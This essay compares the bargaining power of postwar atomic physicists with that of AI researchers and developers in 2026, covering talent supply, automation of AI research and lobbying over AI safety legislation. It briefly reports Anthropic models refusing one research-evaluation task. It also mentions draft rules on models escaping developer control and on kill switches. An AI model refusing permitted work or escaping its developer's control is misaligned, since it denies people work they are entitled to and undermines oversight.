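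The Corps would have made it harder to refuse weapons work, since a young physicist who did so could have been sent to the infantry. Smyth, however, hoped that most of the board's orders would confirm what scientists had already agreed to do, because he thought research suffered when the state directed it too closely. The plan also left the senior physicists free to refuse, although they were the hardest for the government to replace.

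The United States never created the Corps. It did set up a national register of scientists in the early 1950s so it could mobilise them in a war, but mostly it trained more of them.

### The boom in physics doctorates

Before the war, the number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year was on course to double in 18 years. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years, according to Kaiser (2012) in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*. At that pace, annual output grows more than elevenfold in six years. By the mid-1950s, American universities produced as many physics PhDs in two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

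Physics was growing nearly twice as fast as chemistry, but only 12 percent faster than engineering and psychology. Much of the early growth was part of a general boom, as returning veterans went to university with government help. The growth also started from a very low base, because the war had interrupted so many students' training. Physics stood out more over the following two decades, when the Cold War kept demand high. The Soviet Union expanded just as hard, adding new physicists to its workforce at an average growth rate of 10.7 percent a year between 1951 and 1974.

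This training came too late to help the government in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. A student who started a doctorate when Truman announced his decision in January 1950 would probably still have been a student when the United States tested its first large fusion device in November 1952. If most of the experienced bomb designers had refused in 1950, the government could not have trained replacements in time.

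Over 20 years, though, the expansion greatly weakened physicists' position as employees. In the early 1970s, amid cuts in defence and education spending, enrolments fell in nearly every subject, and most of all in physics. Kaiser compares the boom and bust to a speculative bubble. A state can end a shortage of experts by training more, but this may take a decade, and the experts who arrive at the end of the boom suffer much of the harm, as the physicists looking for jobs in 1971 did.

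### How many people can build a frontier model?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who could build a frontier AI model, but company headcounts give a rough idea. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4, so several hundred people at most had built what was then the best model. The paper on DeepSeek's R1 model lists about 200 authors. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is roughly twice as many people as worked at Los Alamos at the end of the war, though many of Anthropic's staff work in sales, support and administration.

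Several companies now train models at or near the frontier, and people have been leaving them for years. Probably thousands of people therefore have direct experience of a frontier training run, far more than the hundred or so in the estimate Brookings cited. This is a guess from headcounts, and it doesn't show how many of those people could lead one.

Pay suggests that a few AI researchers are very hard to replace. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. That is nearly $600,000 per employee for six months based on the September headcount, and the real average was probably higher because the company was growing. In summer 2025, press reports put some of Meta's offers to individual AI researchers above $100 million.

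Those offers also show how easily researchers can change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California courts won't enforce most noncompete agreements. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, recruited researchers from other leading developers, and had a model close to the frontier about two years later. A rich newcomer can therefore build a frontier AI developer at least as quickly as the government got good bomb designs from Livermore.

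In 1950 the government had to pay to train the physicists it wanted. AI companies competing for customers have trained researchers at their own expense, so the government can replace one company's workforce by signing a contract with another. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months without training any researchers.

A government that wanted its own developer would have a harder time. Most federal employees earn less than $200,000 a year, so officials would need a contractor that could pay more. Groves also used a contractor in 1943, though for other reasons. Officials could also fund more doctorates, but universities usually can't afford the compute for a frontier training run, so graduates would still have to get that experience at a company.

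### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully write down. Someone who has read a manual on riding a bicycle will still fall off at first. In a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb design depends on tacit judgement, which designers learn by working alongside experienced colleagues. If everyone stopped designing bombs for long enough, some of that skill would disappear even if the documents survived.

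Livermore's early failures fit that argument, since its physicists had access to secret reports and to people who knew the field. But Livermore was deliberately trying unusual designs, which might have failed at Los Alamos too, so its failures aren't a clean test of the argument.

In AI, tacit knowledge includes knowing whether an improvement in a small experiment will hold up in a much larger model, or whether a sudden jump in a training run's error rate will correct itself. A wrong guess can waste weeks of computing time on tens of thousands of chips. People learn these things on large training runs, which only a few organisations carry out.

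Even with a large talent pool, a few people can be hard to replace. Suppose a company loses its whole training team and can replace 95 percent of it in three months, but needs two years to replace the rest. If the remaining 5 percent do work that nobody else can do, the company needs two years to restore the team's full abilities, however many qualified people apply for the other jobs.

Not everything a company keeps private is tacit. The details Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, for instance, could leak in an email. Tacit knowledge usually leaves a company when an employee does, and a rival can acquire it by hiring that person. It therefore gives leverage mostly to experienced researchers as a group, and to their employer only while they stay.

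### Has compute replaced people as the scarce input?

AI companies now spend much more on compute than on people. Anthropic's personnel costs ran at about $6.3 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Its commitments due in the 12 months after September are about eleven times that, at $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing. OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to capefearadvisors.

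The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on industrial plants, but high spending on an input doesn't show that it is the harder one to replace. An airline spends a great deal on fuel, which it can buy from many suppliers, but it still can't fly without a pilot.

Expensive compute also makes good researchers more valuable. A researcher who made all of Anthropic's computing 1 percent more efficient would save the company about $700 million over those 12 months. This helps explain why a company would offer one person $100 million.

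Researchers' leverage depends partly on who owns the compute. A researcher who resigns keeps her skill but loses access to the chips, and she can use that skill at the frontier again only by joining another organisation with enormous computing power. In 1939 Szilard could do important physics with borrowed equipment and a little radium, but an AI researcher today can do frontier work almost nowhere without depending on a large company or a rich investor.

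### AI that does AI researchers' work

Unlike atomic bombs, AI models can already do part of the work of the people who build them, so past shortages of weapons scientists are a poor guide to how hard those people will be to replace.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at the research work its staff gave them. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to customers.

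These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent had some chance. They are weak evidence about the work researchers kept, and a three-hour task is a small part of a research project. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

The spending figures are harder to dismiss. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and some used as much as $23,000 worth.

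METR studied the effect on a whole company, Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

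If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. A model improves because its developer uses more training compute and because researchers find methods that get more from the same compute. Since growth in compute had not sped up, Cotra estimates that better methods must have been arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments, and she assumes that the two matter equally:

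Pace of new methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten times, because each new method is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times. Cotra adds that Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

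The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour's exponent in that formula were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first step would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. Employees' impressions of their own productivity only weakly support the higher figure. Even the lower range would be a far faster increase than Smyth could have hoped for from the universities.

### Can AI match researchers' judgement?

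Much of the skill that Smyth found scarce in senior scientists was judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models have this judgement. It gave 20 models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested designed each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. The study also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

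The main measure was how much computing time an expert and a model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months.

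The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models were reaching good answers faster, but their final answers were not getting dramatically better.

TasteVal's problems were also easier to judge than much real research, because each had a clear score that took only minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be chance with so few problems. The experts didn't attempt this version, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts were better at recognising when a small improvement was noise.

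Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Most people in both fields combine existing ideas most of the time, and 40 hours on one chip may not leave much room for anything else.

Models do worse at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal didn't test. Anthropic asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of ideas for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human experts. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, models read the research available in 2025 and proposed what to do next. The models' proposals matched the broad directions of papers published in 2026 but fell far behind on concrete methods.

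Both tests score a model on how well it agrees with researchers, so a good idea that the researchers had missed would lower its score. The results are still some evidence that experienced people keep an advantage in deciding what to work on. If so, automation will first reduce the need for junior staff, and the remaining bottleneck will be a smaller group of senior researchers.

### How automation moves leverage to owners

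Automation can make researchers harder or easier to replace, depending on whether AI makes them more productive or does the work without them. A company with 100 researchers might get 1,000 units of research labour a month in either of two ways. AI could make each researcher ten times as productive, so that each contributes 10 units, or each researcher could contribute 1 unit while AI agents produce the other 900 on their own.

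If half the researchers leave, the first company loses 500 units of labour and the second loses 50. On Cotra's formula, research slows by 29 percent at the first company and by about 2.5 percent at the second, even though both had the same staff and output before the walkout.

Today's developers seem closer to the first company. Their researchers still choose the problems, assign tasks to AI agents and deal with the agents' many failures. For now, AI may have increased the staff's leverage over their employers, because an employer loses more work than before when someone leaves.

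AI researchers may not stay hard to replace for long. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who began four years of specialised training now would finish in late 2030. Even if OpenAI misses its date by two years, a government that responded to a shortage of AI researchers as the United States did in the 1950s might finish training new ones just as companies stopped needing them.

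Senior researchers are already asking governments for help. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research. Since Pachocki wants mandatory rules, he presumably doesn't think researchers can slow the industry by themselves.

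As agents do more of the research, leverage shifts from the staff to the company's owners and executives. They control the models, pay for the compute, and can get more research done by running more agents. They also decide what work the agents will refuse. Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Anthropic can change such behaviour with more training, an option Groves did not have when scientists such as Rotblat objected to the work.

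The state could gain too. A government with its own copy of a model currently depends on the developer for the next version. If the copy could do most of the research, the government could improve the model with a small staff and replace the developer faster. The government would still need a lot of compute, suitable training data and a model that wouldn't refuse the work.

A developer might protect itself by keeping its best research models private, as Anthropic did with Model 2. This would not help its researchers, because the company would need fewer of them.

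The company would still need chips. Google makes its own and runs its own data centres, but Anthropic rents most of its compute. The more research depends on compute instead of people, the more a developer like Anthropic can lose if a supplier cuts it off.

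## Do commercial developers have the public standing the physicists had?

A builder that officials can easily replace may still influence them through voters and legislators. This influence depends on the builder's standing, which is how far the public and legislators believe what it says about a technology and act on it. Standing can last after the work is finished because it does not require the state to need anything from the builder. By autumn 1945 the physicists had almost nothing left to withhold, yet within a few months they helped defeat a bill that the War Department had drafted and the president had endorsed.

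### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Scientists at the wartime laboratories began forming associations soon after the bombings, including one at Los Alamos on 30 August 1945. The scientists said little in public at first because the War Department had asked them to show what Szilard called "the greatest possible reserve". Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, dates the end of this reserve to 3 October, when Truman asked Congress to pass a bill named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson.

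The bill would have given a new commission control of atomic materials, plants and technical information. The commission's two most powerful officials, an administrator and a deputy, could in some circumstances have been military officers. Atomic Archive lists the penalties for security violations as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists a prison term of up to five years.

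May allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves spoke for the bill. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had tolerated military control during the war but saw no reason for it in peacetime. They also argued that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", since its security rules could stop anyone from revealing what it did.

Szilard and others went to Washington, met members of Congress and asked the public to help them get more hearings. May gave them a second day of hearings, on 18 October. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. That warning was about as close as the campaign came to threatening to withhold work, and it concerned people who had not yet started.

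By 31 October, scientists from every major project laboratory had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in Washington. It had a small office and one secretary, and only six of the 23 delegates in Washington in November were 35 or older. The scientists quickly found allies. Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, helped with the legal case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, also backed civilian control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

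### What the McMahon Act gave the scientists

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who saw a chance to make his name, took charge of a special Senate committee on atomic energy. Its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from scientists. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill that put full-time civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy, including the weapons. According to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), the bill looked like something the scientists would have written. Groves objected to its weak security rules, the small military role and civilian custody of the bombs.

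In February 1946 Groves leaked the news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which badly damaged the scientists' campaign against secrecy. Wellerstein says Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. In April McMahon's committee added the Restricted Data clause and a Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed forces an official role. The House then added FBI investigations of employees with access to Restricted Data, and a maximum penalty of death for the worst offences. Scientists had already protested against prison terms for security violations, but both House additions survived in the law that Truman signed on 1 August.

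The physicists did get their civilian commission, the AEC, and for some years it had real control. Truman's government feared that the military might use the bombs too soon, so the AEC kept custody of almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, according to The President and the Bomb, the armed forces took custody of nearly every weapon, though they still needed presidential authority to use one.

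Most accounts give the scientists substantial credit for the Act. The National WWII Museum quotes a legal scholar who in 1948 called them "a major political factor" in the legislation. Wellerstein describes "a formidable lobby" that found willing senators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* calls the federation instrumental in passing the Act, though the federation is not a neutral source.

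There is stronger evidence that the scientists helped defeat the May-Johnson bill than that they shaped the final law. Groves had assumed that Congress would accept his recommendations, and at first it seemed likely to. The scientists' protest is the most obvious reason Congress didn't, although Vandenberg and McMahon had ambitions of their own. The scientists had much less control over the McMahon bill once the spy scare began.

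### Why Congress listened to them

The Franck Report, from the same Chicago laboratory, had failed completely a few months earlier. But by October the public knew about the bomb, and Congress was still undecided. Legislators knew almost nothing about atomic energy, and the people who had just built the bomb were offering to teach them. One admiring article called the scientists "awesome creatures" and said that, politically, they were almost men from another planet.

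The physicists also had nothing to sell. They did have a personal stake, because they wanted government money for research and the secrecy rules would have applied to them. But none of them owned shares in a plutonium company, so opponents could not plausibly say that the campaign was meant to raise a firm's profits.

The scientists were fairly united, too. *Federation of American Scientists*, an encyclopedia entry, estimates that about 3,000 American scientists joined the wider movement, and that roughly 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's mission. But they were united only on some subjects. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had worked at the Chicago laboratory, recalled in *Science Advice to the President* (1989) that in a July 1945 poll of 150 people there, 60 percent favoured the military use of the bomb in Japan. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all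 found the May-Johnson bill acceptable. The campaign was mainly the work of younger scientists who agreed on civilian control, whatever they thought about Hiroshima.

The physicists' standing faded within about five years. Negotiations on international control, the goal they cared about most, deadlocked at the United Nations. From 1947, scientists active in the movement had increasing trouble getting security clearances. Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, spent years under suspicion after the House Committee on Un-American Activities accused him of associating with spies. Drueding describes how members were told in internal memos to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, which meant giving up much of the authority they had claimed in 1945. By 1950, political and financial troubles had more or less shut the movement down.

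### How far the public trusts AI companies

AI companies start with much less public trust than the physicists had. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, about 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between two priorities. About 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The wording probably favours regulation, because it mentions slower development as a drawback but not the possibility of falling behind China. Both surveys also predate the events of 2026, which may have changed opinions of particular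 companies.

This distrust does not hurt every argument a company makes. A developer that asks Congress for strict safety rules is asking for something most voters already want, so they can agree without trusting the company. It needs their trust when it asks them to accept its own judgement, for instance that a rule is unnecessary or that an unreleased model is safe.

Individual researchers may have more of the physicists' standing than their employers do, particularly after they resign. Someone who has given up a well-paid job is harder to accuse of having a commercial motive. In September 2026 a departing Anthropic researcher warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that the warning jolted some lawmakers. It also led Representative Ted Lieu to repeat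 his call for a federal law requiring a "kill switch", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This researcher could speak publicly, whereas Rotblat had to promise in 1944 not to tell even his colleagues why he was leaving.

Gold's sources thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027, the one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing. By late October the senators were close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If that is right, one company's objections could delay a bill that the Senate majority leader was helping to write. The delay is evidence that Anthropic had influence, but it doesn't show whether the company wanted stronger or weaker rules.

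### Election money on opposing sides

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future, an opposing political action committee that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The committee's early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money.

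Although these sums are large for a political campaign, the industry can easily afford them. Anthropic takes in $20 million in a little over two hours at its October rate of sales. Ordinary lobbying costs even less, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on it at the federal level in 2025.

The spending also shows how divided AI developers are. In 1945 most atomic scientists would have given a senator the same answer about civilian control, but AI developers can give opposite answers about regulation even when they work at the same company. At OpenAI, Brockman helped fund the campaign for lighter rules, while Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants mandatory ones. Legislators who can't judge the technical arguments may then choose whichever expert suits them.

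### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The company had just published a policy framework that would let governments block dangerous deployments. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

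Some congressional offices then wanted to see the framework written as legislation, and Anthropic quietly gave them a draft, which Politico published on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the text as a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The process would work as follows:

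1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, assesses the company and its models.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of one of these kinds, it reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal court for an order and makes its own case that the model is dangerous.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm that blocking the model would do.

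Under the draft, no other agency or official could have suspended a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quoted on the Defense Production Act, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required courts to weigh the harm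 from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He thought the draft probably made it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

The FRONTIER Act is a high but imperfect standard for comparison. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House proposal that preceded the Act the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Hashim also found some improvements in Anthropic's draft, including its provisions on company security and AI systems that automate AI research.

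Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds for damage and deaths came from California law and agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. But he defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it. He compared that power to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces.

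In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected this comparison, arguing that ordinary workplace dangers can be weighed against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. Even under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz wanted officials to be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court.

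Anthropic's position on the courts is easier to defend than its view that evaluators should need no licence. Its dispute with the Pentagon had shown that officials could punish a developer for what it said, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. The dispute does not justify leaving evaluators unlicensed, because a strict licensing rule would have bound every developer and given officials little extra power to single one out.

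On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said the team had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said he had not read the text. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of what he wanted, but a company asking for public trust gave legislators a proposed law that its chief executive hadn't checked.

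In 1945 military lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill with help from Bush and Conant, and younger scientists pressed Congress into holding more hearings on it. In 2026 an AI developer drafted the legislation itself, and outside advocates pressed for more scrutiny of it, as the younger scientists had in 1945.

### Do safety warnings serve the companies' interests?

Critics have long suspected developers of using safety as a commercial strategy. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. To use invented numbers, if a new law cost every developer $40 million a year in audits, Anthropic would pay about 0.05 percent of its revenue at the October rate, while a start-up with sales of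 $200 million would pay 20 percent. Warnings can also work as advertising, because saying that a model might be dangerous suggests that it is powerful.

The companies' best reply is that they know things nobody else does. The NSA learned from AI companies how quickly their models were advancing in code-breaking, and outsiders would have been worse off if the companies had kept quiet to avoid looking self-interested. A warning can be true even when the company issuing it stands to profit, but the profit motive is a reason for legislators to give more weight to the evidence behind the warning than to the company's reputation.

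Developers also sometimes ask for rules that would cost them money. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, in 2025, and its June proposals included mandatory testing. But a rule that costs every competitor about the same doesn't put the company that asks for it at a disadvantage. Refusing the Pentagon was a more convincing sign of sincerity, because Anthropic lost business to its competitors by doing so. The leaked draft is evidence against its sincerity. The draft was confidential, so Anthropic had less reason to write it for public approval, and it was weaker than many supporters expected from the company's public statements.

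John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that AI developers should follow the atomic scientists' example. One lesson he draws is that civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology through an open democratic process. The physicists could ask for this more easily because the government already owned the bomb, and they were asking it to move control from one public body to another. An AI company that makes the same request is offering to give up control of its own property.

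### Can money make up for lower trust?

A company can buy much of what the physicists' federation lacked. It can pay for advertisements, employ a permanent staff in Washington and supply legislative text when a congressional office asks, and it can keep doing so for years, even when the public has lost interest. The physicists' campaign depended on unusual public attention, and they struggled to pay for an organisation once that attention faded.

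But opponents can outspend a company. Leading the Future's planned budget was more than six times Anthropic's donation, whereas nobody could have cancelled out the scientists' prestige in 1945 by spending money. A developer also can't easily use money to convince people of evidence that it keeps secret. Spending more on politics makes its warnings easier to dismiss as lobbying.

AI developers' money will probably give them political influence for longer than the physicists' public standing did, provided the companies stay rich. A spy scare weakened the scientists within six months of Hiroshima, and their movement had little force after five years. A developer could lose its reputation just as quickly and still fund candidates at the next election. It could still block bills or win favourable terms in them, though it would find it harder to persuade Congress of a danger that only its own staff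 had seen.

Either resource has its most lasting effect when it produces a law. The AEC kept atomic energy under civilian control until Congress abolished the agency in the mid-1970s, about 25 years after the scientists' movement collapsed. The law that created the AEC also contained secrecy rules that the scientists had failed to keep out, and those rules lasted even longer.
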